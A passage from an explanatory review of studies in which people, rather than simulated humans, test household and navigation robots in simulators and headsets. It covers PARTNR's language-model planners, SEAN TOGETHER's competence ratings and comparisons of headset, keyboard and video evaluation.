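With automated partners, Plan-Pop3 succeeded far more often and collided less, so a developer who had only those results would probably have chosen it. With people, that choice would not have raised the success rate or reduced collisions, and the robot might have been slightly slower.

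Puig and colleagues acknowledge that people worked from a screen and arrows, while the avatars had the simulator's own data. This information gap also affects relative efficiency, which compares each partner working with the robot to the same partner working alone. Someone who is slow alone, because they have to look around and get used to the controls, leaves the robot more time to save. Learn-Single's rise from 106% to 134% may therefore partly reflect how slowly people do the task alone.

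### When the robot's planner is a language model

A larger live study in the same simulator gives a clearer example of automated tests producing the wrong ranking. *PARTNR* replaced the two-object task with plain-English instructions, such as clearing the dirty plates or putting toys away before moving the plants. Some tasks must be done in a certain order. Others include steps that only the human avatar can do, such as washing a dish.

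The robot's planner was a large language model that received a text description of the home and chose the next action from a list. The team tested two planners, both based on Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024:

- The *70B planner* has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action.
- The *8B planner* has 8 billion parameters. The team trained it to copy actions from successful runs of the larger model.

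An annotation company recruited 129 non-expert adults in the United States. They used a keyboard and mouse through a browser, while the simulation ran on a remote server. They watched a training video and did four practice episodes before each experiment, plus one in each new home. A task took three to five minutes on average.

In the four conditions, one person did the task alone, two people did it together, or one person worked with a robot controlled by either the 70B or the 8B planner. When two people worked together, one of them controlled the robot, so this condition shows what the robot's body can achieve when a person makes its decisions. Participants could see their partner's view in a small window, which probably made it easier to coordinate than it would be in a real home.

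The team used two sets of 1,000 tasks, a validation set and a test set:

| Who did the task | Steps, validation | Success, validation | Steps, test | Success, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3,047 | 93% | 3,938 | 89% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 93% | 2,668 | 85% |
| Person with 70B planner | 4,268 | 91% | 4,080 | 87% |
| Person with 8B planner | 3,443 | 92% | 3,403 | 87% |

The success rates are higher than they would be on a first attempt. Participants had up to three tries at each task, and after a failed try they read an explanation of what went wrong. The team kept the successful try, or the most complete one if none succeeded. It also removed from the benchmark any task that nobody had completed in six tries.

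On the validation set, both planners slowed people down. Relative efficiency, calculated as in Habitat 3.0, was 71% with the 70B planner and 88% with the 8B planner. Two people working together reached 129%, so the robot's body didn't cause the slowdown.

*PARTNR*'s appendix describes the same slowdown on the test set, but its table shows that people needed fewer steps with the 8B planner (3,403) than alone (3,938), a relative efficiency of 116%. The difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's best-known conclusion, that robots controlled by language models make people slower, holds for both planners on the other set of tasks but only for the 70B planner on the test set.

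### A slow planner looks fine in an automated test

Before the live study, *PARTNR* tested the planners with a simulated human controlled by a language model. On the test set, the 70B planner finished 63% of its tasks and the 8B planner 51%, and the 70B planner needed slightly fewer steps. With people, the two had the same success rate, but the 8B planner needed almost 700 fewer steps, so a developer who relied on the automated results would have chosen the slower planner.

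The team's explanation is that with real people, a fast answer matters more than a good success rate. The 70B planner took about 4.6 seconds to choose each action when it ran on two graphics cards, compared with about half a second for the 8B planner. This delay barely affected the automated step counts. On the validation set, the two planners needed 3,295 and 3,229 steps, although an average episode took 36 minutes of real time with the larger one and 25 with the smaller. In 4.6 seconds, a real person can walk across a room and pick up the object that the robot was about to fetch, whereas the simulated human presumably didn't get ahead while the robot's planner was working. The live study gave the 70B planner four graphics cards, which may have shortened its pauses, but people still finished sooner with the smaller model.

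Tests with the simulated human also made the robot look much more helpful than it was with people. In automated tests on the validation set, the robot did 60% of the work using the 70B planner. With people, it did 16% using that planner and 26% using the 8B planner. The robots in Habitat 3.0 also did less of the work with people than with automated partners, but the drop was only about 9 percentage points.

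It is less obvious why a slow robot would make someone slower than they are alone, since they could ignore it. Waiting is probably a bigger cause than duplicated work. If someone leaves the plates to the robot and starts on the cups, they may not notice for a while that the plates are still on the table. Duplicated work doesn't seem to be the main reason because, with either planner, 12% to 13% of the pair's actions on the validation set did nothing to advance the task, compared with 15% for two people, who were by far the fastest.

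People made up for the robot's mistakes here too. On the validation set, the 70B planner's success rate was 73% with the simulated human and 91% with people. *PARTNR* attributes the high success rates with people to their ability to adapt to the planner's errors, an ability the simulated human lacked. Some of the difference may also come from the extra tries.

The paper's headline comparison is 93% for people against 30% for language models. The 30% is for a pair of simulated agents that had to recognise objects from camera images and use learned skills for moving and grasping. With perfect perception and idealised skills, the same planner reached 73%, so much of the 63-point gap comes from perception and physical skills rather than the planner's decisions.

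### Newer planners, simulated humans

These results are for planners from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) tested later models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on the same benchmark to see whether models that reason step by step are better at household tasks.

Two experiments from 2026 examine coordination in more detail, both using a simulated human instead of a live participant. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) let the robot and the simulated human send each other messages. With the three language models tested, messaging reduced how often both agents chose the same action on the same object by 41 to 93 percentage points. But the pairs that exchanged messages completed fewer tasks than those that didn't.

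Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested four planners, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, on 1,000 validation tasks. In the original benchmark, the robot also received whatever the simulated human could see. The researchers removed this advantage, then restored some of it in controlled amounts. When the two agents were in the same room and could see what each other was doing, every planner wasted less effort. When the agents could share what they knew about the objects, they needed up to 25% fewer steps, though their success rate hardly changed.

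The researchers also told the planners to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, which lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of planner and available information. Even with complete knowledge of the home, the two Llama planners predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. In Puig and colleagues' study, people at a keyboard guessed what the robot was about to do and used those guesses to help it. If these planners are typical, a person working with one will have to do most of the anticipating.

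## What have people in headsets shown about robots that guide them?

The keyboard studies in Habitat measured how fast people worked with a robot, but not what they thought of it. The SEAN TOGETHER data set partly fills that gap. For *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, 60 people in headsets followed a simulated robot through a warehouse and rated it along the way. They preferred a robot that drove efficiently to one that spun on the spot or went the wrong way. When other people saw a record of the same moments, they guessed the exact rating less than half the time.

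### A guide that makes mistakes on purpose

The participants were 18 to 43 years old, and most were university students. They were somewhat familiar with robots and less so with virtual reality. Each wore a Vive Pro Eye headset and followed the Fetch robot to a red cross on the warehouse floor, without knowing in advance where the cross was. Software-controlled pedestrians walked around the same warehouse. A session consisted of four trips with different starting points and destinations, took 45 minutes to an hour, and paid $15.

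On each trip the robot switched between three behaviours:

- *Normal navigation*, for 40 seconds. The robot followed an efficient route that avoided collisions and kept out of people's personal space.
- *Spinning*, for 20 seconds. The robot turned on the spot, which the researchers expected people to take for confusion.
- *Wrong way*, for 20 seconds. The robot drove away from the destination, using the same route planner with a false goal.

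After each mistake, the robot navigated normally again, then made another mistake that the software picked at random. Nobody told the participants about this pattern. The researchers wanted the robot to behave badly regularly, but not so often that people got bored or lost track of what was going on.

The simulation paused four seconds before each switch and eight seconds after it. The longer delay after the switch gave people time to see what the robot was now doing. During each pause, participants rated the robot's competence, the clarity of its intentions and how surprising its behaviour was, each from 1 to 5.

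Two of the three answers tended to rise and fall together, and surprise tended to fall as they rose. Every pair had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and a single underlying factor explained 77% of the variation. This suggests that people formed one overall impression of the robot as good or bad, so SEAN TOGETHER is weak evidence about robots with mixed qualities, such as one that is competent but hard to read.

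### Freezing the warehouse

Researchers who study physical robots usually hand out a questionnaire at the end of a session, because an interruption can change how the person and the robot behave afterwards. But one rating for a whole trip can't separate 20 seconds of spinning from the good navigation before it. Participants could instead watch a video of their session and rate it moment by moment, but this is slow and tiring. In virtual reality, researchers can pause everything, including the other pedestrians, ask their questions, and resume from the same moment.

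The person still knows there was an interruption. SEAN TOGETHER has 2,969 samples, about 50 per participant. Someone who has to rate a robot's competence 50 times will probably start looking for mistakes.

The deliberate mistakes were also safer with a virtual robot. The researchers needed these mistakes because a robot that always navigated well would have received few low ratings, and a model can't learn to recognise bad impressions without examples of them.

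The same team later used both techniques with a physical robot on the Yale campus. The robot stopped and showed a red light while the person following it answered the questions on a mobile device. Everyone else in the corridor could keep walking, so the scene might change during a pause. The 45 passers-by who agreed to follow the robot supplied 235 samples, about five each.

### What the followers supplied

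Software could have moved the follower, as it did the other pedestrians in the warehouse. The recordings would then have contained the same kinds of positions and headings, but no opinions. A developer could program an automated avatar to give a rating of one out of five whenever the robot spins, but those ratings would only reflect what the developer already believed.

Much the same is true of facial expressions. The headset recorded the direction of each participant's gaze and 73 measurements of eye and lip movements. If an animator makes an automated avatar frown at a spinning robot, that isn't evidence that people frown at spinning robots, or that they frown at them more than at robots that go the wrong way.

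Some participants also did things outside the task, such as getting in the way of the robot they were supposed to follow. These moments were among the hardest for a learned model to interpret.

### Guessing what the follower thought

A robot at work can't stop every half-minute to ask people for a rating. If software could infer their opinions from how they move and look, the robot could detect when it was doing badly. To find out how hard this is, the researchers first had people try it.

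They took two samples from each of the 60 participants, one from before the robot's behaviour changed and one from after. Each sample covered the eight seconds before a rating, with five snapshots per second. They recruited 100 observers online and paid a small bonus for each correct guess. Some observers saw only an animated face that reproduced the follower's expressions. Others saw only a map showing the robot, the follower, nearby pedestrians, obstacles, the destination and the direction of the follower's gaze. A third condition showed both the face and the map. Ten different observers rated each sample in each condition.

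The team then trained several kinds of model on 2,280 of the remaining samples, used 569 more to tune them, and tested them on the same 120 samples that the observers had seen. The model that generally did best was a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. These are the percentages of exactly correct guesses on the five-point scale:

| Question | What they saw | Human observers | Random forest | Random guessing |
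|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Face | 19% | 33% | 21% |
| Competence | Map | 40% | 52% | 21% |
| Competence | Both | 42% | 52% | 20% |
| Surprise | Face | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Surprise | Map | 30% | 40% | 21% |
| Surprise | Both | 32% | 34% | 18% |
| Intention | Face | 21% | 37% | 23% |
| Intention | Map | 37% | 43% | 22% |
| Intention | Both | 41% | 41% | 19% |

The observers did no better than chance when they saw only the face. The random forest did somewhat better, so the measurements of the face must contain some information about the rating. The researchers suggest that the observers may have missed it because the animated head didn't reproduce subtle expressions well. When the observers had both views, the face significantly reduced their errors only on the question about intentions.

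The map was much more useful, but this depends a lot on the design of the experiment. The robot had only three behaviours, and two were blatant mistakes. The map also showed the destination, which the follower couldn't know until the cross came into view. Anyone who sees the robot driving away from its goal can guess that the rating was low without looking at the follower. So the high scores from the map probably reflect knowledge of what people dislike in a robot more than an ability to read a particular person's reaction. The face might matter more if the mistakes were subtler or the behaviour divided opinion.

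The researchers also looked at the samples where the observers and the random forest differed most. In 64% of the cases where the random forest was more accurate, the robot had kept to one main behaviour with small deviations, such as heading for the goal but stopping now and then behind an obstacle. In 68% of the cases where the observers were more accurate, the robot had changed behaviour partway through or the follower had done something unusual. The team suspects that people could draw on general knowledge in these cases, while the model had been trained on too few similar examples.

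The learned models did better than the observers on most measures, but their advantage was limited. No single type of model was always best, and when judging intentions with both views, the observers were at least as accurate as any model. The models had also been trained on 2,280 labelled samples, while the observers probably had little more than the instructions.

### Low ratings are easier to spot than exact ones

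The researchers merged the five points into two groups because, for many purposes, a robot only needs to detect whether it is doing badly. For competence, ratings of 1 and 2 counted as low and ratings of 3 to 5 as medium to high. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The human observers scored 0.69 for competence, 0.64 for surprise and 0.69 for intention.

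The team also tested the models on new people by training each model on 59 participants, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this until everyone had been left out once. Averaged over the three questions, F1 was 0.25 on the five-point scale and 0.62 with two groups. The researchers see this as a sign that the models can work for new users.

Most of the rise in F1 from 0.25 to 0.62 could come from the question being easier, with two options instead of five. If all ratings were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.2 with five options and 0.5 with two. A detector with an F1 of 0.62 would also be wrong often enough that a robot shouldn't apologise every time it goes off. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask the person in such cases, which seems more sensible.

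### Following a physical robot on campus

To test whether any of this works outside the headset, the researchers drove a Pioneer 3-DX, a wheeled base, around an indoor pedestrian tunnel and an L-shaped entrance corridor at Yale. They had added a screen with a face, a laser scanner, and cameras pointing forwards and backwards. They recruited passers-by as participants. The robot performed the same three behaviours as in the warehouse, and participants answered the questions at the same points.

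They used only the map-like data this time. The robot's view of the follower's face was often blocked, and the headset results had suggested that the face mattered less anyway. The physical robot also couldn't see everyone around it, whereas the simulator had supplied the position of every nearby pedestrian. To make the comparison fair, the team cut the headset data down to what the real cameras could have covered and to the five nearest people. These are the F1 scores with two groups of ratings, always for people whose ratings the model had not trained on:

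| Question | Trained and tested in headset | Trained in headset, tested on campus | Trained and tested on campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Intention | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

For competence and intention, a model trained on a couple of hundred campus samples did slightly better on campus than one trained on nearly 3,000 headset samples. A small amount of real data might therefore be more useful than a large amount of virtual data, but the campus scores varied widely from person to person, with standard deviations between 0.33 and 0.41, because five or so ratings per passer-by are too few to score a model reliably. The safest conclusion is that a model trained in the headset has some use in a real corridor. Different people took part, so the demonstration also can't show whether the same person would have reacted to both robots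 in the same way.

### Making a robot look more competent

The team has posted the headset and campus data on the project page for *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, the published version of its paper. At least three projects from 2026 build on the headset ratings, but none of them ran new sessions with people in headsets.

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* addresses a weakness of ordinary prediction, which doesn't separate causes from correlations. If ratings tend to be high when the follower is close to the robot, a random forest can use that pattern to predict ratings. But moving the person closer wouldn't necessarily improve their opinion, since they may be close because the robot is guiding them well. To choose a better action, the robot needs a model of what causes high ratings.

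The researchers used a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. They drew the arrows by hand and estimated the probabilities from the headset data. In their diagram, four things influence perceived competence: the robot's initial angle to the goal, how much it turns in total over eight seconds, whether it turns towards or away from the goal, and whether it gets closer to the goal. Arrows also lead from the follower's opinion and the robot's motion to the follower's movement. The researchers left out walls and other pedestrians because the data set was too small to support a more complicated model.

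The network sorts each movement into one of a few typical patterns. There are ten patterns for distance to the goal, eleven for turning, and four ranges for each of the two remaining quantities. That makes 10 × 11 × 4 × 4 = 1,760 possible combinations, for fewer than 3,000 samples. Many combinations must be rare or absent, and the method allows for this when it looks for a better movement:

1. The network estimates the probability that a person would rate the current movement as competent.
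2. If the estimate is low, the program tries combinations that differ by a single step in one quantity, such as a slightly different turn.
3. It ignores any combination that occurs five times or fewer in the data.
4. If none of the alternatives has an estimated probability above 90%, it tries combinations one step further away, and so on.

The search moves outwards in small steps, so it finds one of the smallest changes that should be enough. It also avoids changing the initial angle where possible, since a robot can't change which way it was already facing.

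On people it hadn't trained on, the network reached an F1 of 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for intention, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 for a random forest. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.62 above, because this team counted a middling rating of 3 as low, while the data set's creators counted it as high.

### Eighty people watching from above

To test the altered movements, the researchers recruited 80 people online in two groups of 40. Each person watched 20 short videos, ten with the robot's original behaviour and ten of the same scenes with its behaviour altered. The videos showed the warehouse from above, with arrows for the robot and the people and a green rectangle for the destination. After each video, the viewers estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how competent the follower would have found the robot.

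One group saw scenes in which the network had correctly predicted a low rating. Their average score rose from 1.96 for the original movements to 3.59 for the altered ones, an increase of 83%. The other group saw scenes in which the network had predicted a low rating but the follower had given a high one. Their average rose from 2.69 to 3.42, an increase of 27%.

These differences are large, but they come from people who could see the destination. An arrow that heads straight for a green rectangle looks competent from above. A follower who doesn't know where the robot is going can't judge it that way and might think more about whether they can keep up.

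The viewers also never saw anyone respond to the new behaviour. The researchers couldn't know what the follower would have done, so they kept the follower's original path. In some videos, the robot now drove off towards the goal while the follower still walked as if the robot were spinning, and a gap opened between them. The researchers point out that viewers might have thought the robot was going too fast. A real follower would presumably have set off after it, and the researchers propose a new study in virtual reality to find out.

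The second group's results show a risk in replacing followers with viewers. Every follower in those ten scenes had rated the robot's original behaviour 4 or 5, yet the online viewers gave it 2.69 on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the network can find more cases where an average user would want the robot to do better. It could equally mean that the encounter seemed better to the person in it than to people looking down on a diagram. The scenes aren't typical, because the researchers picked them for the disagreement between the network and the follower. Still, a developer with only the viewers' scores would have tried to improve behaviour that the followers were happy with.

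### The same model on a physical robot

In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) moved the causal network, without retraining it, to a wheeled service robot called TIAGo. Because their robot patrolled a laboratory and its corridors without guiding anyone, they removed the follower's movement and the question about intentions from the network.

The robot normally used its standard navigation software. The network predicted how competent the robot would look over the next eight seconds if it kept its present speed and rate of turn. If the estimated chance of a good rating was below 50%, the network set the robot's speed for one second and then made a new prediction. The researchers limited these interventions to a tenth of a metre per second to avoid abrupt movements.

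They compared the two versions on 30 runs, ten each on straight stretches, around corners and with obstacles:

| Measure | Straight | Corner | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted competence, standard software | 93% | 25% | 74% |
| Predicted competence, with causal network | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Share of time standing still, standard software | 1% | 47% | 12% |
| Share of time standing still, with causal network | 6% | 11% | 8% |

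The network helped most around corners, where the robot spent far less time standing still than with the standard software, though it took a less direct path. On straight stretches there was little to improve, and the network's interventions mainly slowed the robot down. In some runs the network drove the robot close to a wall or towards one, because it has no information about walls. The same fault had appeared in one of the 20 scenes in the online study, where it could do no damage.

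The predicted competence in this table comes from the network that chose the robot's movements, not from people who met the robot. A higher value therefore mostly confirms that the robot moved in ways the network rates highly. The time spent standing still is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the network's predictions. Liang and colleagues also labelled 57 eight-second stretches by hand as competent or not. At the best threshold, their labels and the network's agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers know what good navigation looks like to an engineer, but a person who has just stepped aside for the robot might label the same stretches differently.

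### Getting more from the same ratings

Ratings are scarce because each one takes a participant's time. In *STARS*, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of them by first training a model on movement, without any ratings. The model receives a short scene as a network of people and robots, with the changing distance and angle between every pair. It learns to compress the scene into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the original from them. To do this well, it has to capture who is approaching, following or avoiding whom. The researchers then train only a very simple classifier to predict ratings from those numbers.

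They trained the model on SEAN TOGETHER and on SocialNav-SUB, a collection of encounters between pedestrians and a robot. The better of their two versions predicted low and high ratings with an F1 of 0.80 for competence, 0.74 for surprise and 0.73 for intention. An ordinary neural network without the compression step did almost as well, scoring 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70. The new method was clearly better on SocialNav-SUB, where the task was to recognise what pedestrians were doing, such as avoiding or following someone.

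The model predicted the headset ratings about as well when it learned about movement only from SocialNav-SUB as when it learned from both collections. The ratings still had to come from people in headsets, but the much larger job of learning how people and robots move around each other apparently didn't require them. This is encouraging for anyone who can't run many headset sessions.

However, the test set contained only 4% of the 60 participants, which is two or three people. The researchers trained each model ten times and report standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.03 for these scores. With so few people in the test, those figures mainly reflect differences between training runs and can't show how much accuracy varies from person to person. The study that introduced the causal network tested on all 60 participants in turn and found a standard deviation of about 0.1.

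### When the robot gives the instructions

The Fetch guided people by driving ahead of them, but the robot in the Human Navigation task guides them with words. The task runs on SIGVerse, a virtual-reality platform from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The robot's software tells a person in a headset how to carry out a job in a virtual home. The person does the physical work, so the robot succeeds only if they understand the instructions.

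Inamura and Mizuchi (2020) built the SIGVerse platform because observing people around physical robots takes a long time. They cite one project that needed 25 days in a shopping mall and another that needed about two months in a primary school. On SIGVerse, participants can join over the internet, and several can enter the same scene at once. The researchers tried it out at RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots.

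The robot's control software can run on a physical robot without modification. To connect it to the simulator, the researchers replaced the usual link between Unity and the Robot Operating System, which delivered only 0.55 camera images a second in their test, or about one every two seconds. Their replacement delivered almost 58 a second. One participant's movements took about 70 milliseconds to appear on another's computer, whether two, four or eight computers were connected, though all of these were in one place and used a local server.

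Like Habitat and iGibson 2.0, the platform can record and replay sessions, and its recordings include what the robot and the person say to each other. Recording speech matters because spoken guidance may fail because of what was said rather than how anyone moved. Sixteen outside raters assessed 196 sessions of Human Navigation, and the recordings contained moments of confusion and misunderstanding.

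An automated avatar would be a poor test of such instructions. Suppose the robot tells its listener to take the cup on the table, and there are two cups and two tables. An avatar that receives the simulator's label for the target picks up the correct cup every time, so the developer never learns that the instruction was ambiguous. A person looks around, picks the nearer cup, and perhaps waits for the robot to say whether it was the right one. A developer who sees this can rewrite the instruction, or make the robot add a detail when the listener hesitates.

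Inamura and Mizuchi also describe a regression that relates the outsiders' ratings to ten measures of a session. If such a formula is accurate, a competition can score robots consistently without a panel of judges for each attempt. But the formula can only be as good as the ratings, which came from people who were not wearing the headset. In SEAN TOGETHER, outsiders often misjudged what the follower thought. Confusion over spoken instructions may be easier to see from outside, since a person who opens the wrong cupboard has visibly misunderstood, but it is harder to tell how annoyed they were.

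VRGym's ten-person greeting experiment involved no route or instructions. With so few participants, it is better evidence that researchers can stage such an encounter in virtual reality than evidence of how people generally greet a robot.

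## Does the headset add anything over a keyboard or a video?

People who watched the SEAN warehouse scenes online didn't always agree with those who followed the robot in a headset, but the headset is only one possible reason. The followers also saw the robot from behind instead of from above, and they chose how closely to follow it.

A headset may add three things:

- a *first-person view*, so the person sees the robot from where the avatar stands
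- *control* over the avatar's movement, so the person can keep up, hang back or get out of the way
- *presence*, the feeling of being in the virtual place rather than looking at a display

Cheaper interfaces provide some of these too:

| What the person uses | First-person view | Control over movement | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead video | No | None | Weak |
| First-person video | Yes | None | Weak |
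| Keyboard, often in a browser | Usually | Keys | Weak |
| Headset, standing still or carried along a set path | Yes | Head only | Stronger |
| Headset, free to move | Yes | Head, hands and some real steps | Stronger |

To find out what presence, a first-person view or steering an avatar contributes, researchers have to compare two set-ups that differ in that feature and little else. Four studies come close to doing this for one or another of the three, but none had people steer an avatar both with a keyboard and in a headset. The studies suggest that people judge a robot more harshly when it passes close to them in first person, and that steering an avatar can raise or lower a robot's ratings, depending on the task. People prefer watching robots in a headset to watching them on a screen, but it is less clear that they judge the robots differently.

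### Steering an avatar or watching a video

In *SEAN-EP*, Tsoi, Hussein and colleagues (2020) had some people use a browser to steer an avatar that followed a simulated Kuri, a small home robot. Others watched videos of such encounters in the same simulator. The people who steered found their survey less mentally demanding, but they rated the robot as less competent than the viewers did, perhaps because having to keep up with it made them notice its hesitations more.

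Both groups saw a simulated robot, so this comparison can't show whose ratings were closer to what people would think of a real one. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, added a real laboratory. They recruited 213 people and kept the data of 160, after excluding the rest mostly for technical problems and incomplete recordings or surveys. There were 40 people in each of four groups:

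- people who met a real robot in the laboratory
- people who watched a video of one of those meetings
- people who steered an avatar through a simulated copy of the laboratory, using a keyboard and a browser
- people who watched a video of one of those simulated meetings

Nobody wore a headset. A camera on the participant's chest filmed the real meetings, and the simulated ones were recorded from the avatar's position. Each viewer watched one participant's session and answered the same questions. Viewers and participants therefore had roughly the same view of the robot, and the main difference was that only participants had control.

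The robot was a Pioneer 3-DX, the model that later guided people around the Yale campus, with a laptop on top to display messages. In the *following task*, it led the person around obstacles made of large plastic blocks. In the *art task*, it took the person to four pictures, some of them supposedly fakes, and asked them to count objects in each one. While the person counted, the robot drove away and waited. It started back only when the person began to move away from the picture.

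After each task, people rated the robot's competence and how uncomfortable it made them, both from 1 to 7. They also rated, from 1 to 5, its *social information processing*, meaning its apparent ability to work out what people feel, want and think. At the end they rated their workload from 1 to 7. The table shows the statistically significant overall differences. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

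| Rating | Comparison | Averages | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, following task | Real / simulated | 4.85 / 4.55 | 0.16 |
| Competence, art task | Taking part / watching | 5.56 / 5.20 | 0.18 |
| Social information processing, following task | Real / simulated | 2.23 / 2.56 | 0.41 |
| Social information processing, art task | Real / simulated | 2.47 / 2.79 | 0.35 |
| Mental demand | Real / simulated | 2.45 / 3.15 | 0.46 |
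| Effort | Real / simulated | 2.51 / 3.18 | 0.42 |
| Frustration | Real / simulated | 1.68 / 2.21 | 0.38 |

The two effect sizes given for competence are probably half what they should be. The paper also gives a test statistic for each comparison. Converting these statistics into effect sizes for two groups of 80 reproduces all the other values in the table, but gives 0.33 and 0.37 for competence. The researchers call the effects on competence very small, but they may be about as large as those on social information processing.

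### When taking part makes the robot look better

In the art task, participants rated the robot as more competent than viewers did. In the task where people followed the robot, the result was reversed in the real laboratory. Viewers of the real robot rated its competence at 5.05, while the people who had followed it rated it at 4.65 (p = 0.05, reported effect size 0.22).

Tsoi and colleagues were surprised that the art task's results contradicted those of the earlier browser study. They suggest possible reasons: the laboratory had more obstacles and fewer people, people may expect different things of the Pioneer than of the Kuri, and the art task was more complex. Their following task used the same Pioneer and obstacles as the art task but gave a result like the earlier study's, so the task seems the most likely reason. A participant who walked away from a picture could notice that the robot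 then came to meet them, while a viewer who saw the robot drive up had less reason to connect it to anything the person had done.

So a developer can't correct for the use of video by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A video may make a robot that people only have to follow look better than it is, and make one that responds to them look worse.

Keyboard control seems to be a reasonable substitute for meeting a real robot when people are rating its competence. In the art task, people who met the robot rated its competence 5.59, and the published averages imply a rating of about 5.53 from people who used a keyboard. People who watched the simulated sessions rated it 5.11, significantly lower than those who met the robot. The following task also showed no significant difference between keyboard users and people who met the robot, but with 40 people per group, the study could have missed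 a modest difference.

The keyboard did worse for social information processing. In the following task, people who steered an avatar rated the robot 2.60 and people who met it rated it 2.11, an effect size of 0.60. Viewers of the simulated sessions rated it 2.53, also significantly higher than the rating from people who met it. Viewers of the real sessions must have averaged about 2.35, closer to the real meeting than either simulated group. Tsoi and colleagues suspect that the avatar influenced people's judgement because it looked less realistic than a person and could do much less. Perhaps a robot seems more perceptive when the human next to it can only walk and turn. A developer who relied on the browser would have overestimated how well the robot seemed to understand people.

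The discomfort ratings are less useful. They showed no significant effect of either simulation or taking part, and two differences that came close to significance (both p = 0.06, with reported effect sizes of 0.21) point in opposite directions. In the following task, discomfort was 2.47 for viewers of the simulation and 2.17 for people who met the robot. In the art task, it was 1.71 for viewers of the real robot and 2.06 for people who met it. All of these ratings are near the bottom of a seven-point scale. Since the robot hardly bothered anyone in person, we can't tell from them whether a keyboard would hide the unpleasantness of a robot that did. There were also no significant differences in *social presentation*, which is how desirable the robot seemed as a social partner.

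### Simulated meetings take more effort

Taking part required less effort than watching in the real laboratory, but not in the simulation. People who met the real robot rated their effort at 1.98, while viewers of those meetings gave 3.05. People at a keyboard gave 3.53, and the averages imply about 2.8 for viewers of the simulated meetings. Mental demand and frustration didn't depend significantly on whether people took part, so the study doesn't confirm the earlier finding that steering is less mentally demanding than watching. Physical demand and time pressure were low in every group.

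The simulated laboratory was plainer than the real one, and the researchers suggest that people may have had to work harder to interpret it. The controls may also have added effort, since keeping an avatar behind a robot with keys takes more thought than walking behind one, at least at first. A headset might reduce that effort by letting people turn their heads and take real steps, but this study can't show whether it would.

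Recruitment and setting may also have affected the results. The people who met the real robot were recruited through flyers and word of mouth and had an experimenter in the room. The other three groups were recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and took part remotely. Some of the apparent effect of simulation could therefore come from taking part remotely, with its distractions and technical problems. Tsoi and colleagues propose repeating the study with everyone in the laboratory.

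They still treat in-person studies as the standard and recommend that researchers choosing a method weigh time, cost, safety, robot availability and simulation quality. If a real meeting isn't possible, they prefer an interactive simulation to a video, because the video ratings seemed to differ more from the in-person ones. They add that video of a real robot may be the better choice where workload matters. Their general preference for simulation rests mainly on the competence ratings, which differed from the in-person ones in one of the two tasks for each kind of video. A researcher studying whether a robot seems socially perceptive would have more reason to film a real robot.

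### Where the viewer stands

In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) kept the headset the same and changed the view. Their 24 participants wore a Meta Quest 3 and watched a simulated Toyota service robot drive through two groups of three pedestrians walking towards each other. They saw the same encounter from above, through the eyes of the pedestrian the robot passed most closely, at 0.95 metres, and through the eyes of one it passed at about 2.5 metres.

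Participants watched the scenes but did not steer. In the first-person scenes, the view moved with the walking pedestrian at 0.85 metres a second, which the researchers kept slow to reduce motion sickness. The robot followed a path computed in advance, so neither side could react to the other and the study was not a human-in-the-loop test.

The robot behaved in three ways. It followed a path from a standard planner, a path from a learned policy that changed lanes earlier, or the learned path with a nod of its head. It nodded at the person whose view the participant had, from about 2.5 metres away, and slowed to 60% of its normal speed while doing so. After each of the nine scenes, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on *sociability* (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly) and *disturbance* (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird). These are the averages:

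| Rating and behaviour | From above | Distant pedestrian | Near pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability, standard planner | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 |
| Sociability, learned policy | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Sociability, learned policy with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 |
| Disturbance, standard planner | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Disturbance, learned policy | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Disturbance, learned policy with nod | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |

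Participants rated the robot significantly more disturbing from the near pedestrian's view than from above (p = 0.036) or from the distant pedestrian's view (p = 0.008). The difference was about half a point, and even close up the robot averaged only 2.7, so the overhead view made a mildly disturbing robot look slightly less disturbing. But the robot was passing people in an open space, and the gap might be larger for a robot that comes up behind someone in a narrow kitchen.

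The distant view scored significantly higher on sociability than the near view (p = 0.0006), and the overhead view didn't differ significantly from either. According to one figure caption in the paper, sociability didn't differ significantly between the viewpoints, but this conflicts with the paper's own test of the near and distant views.

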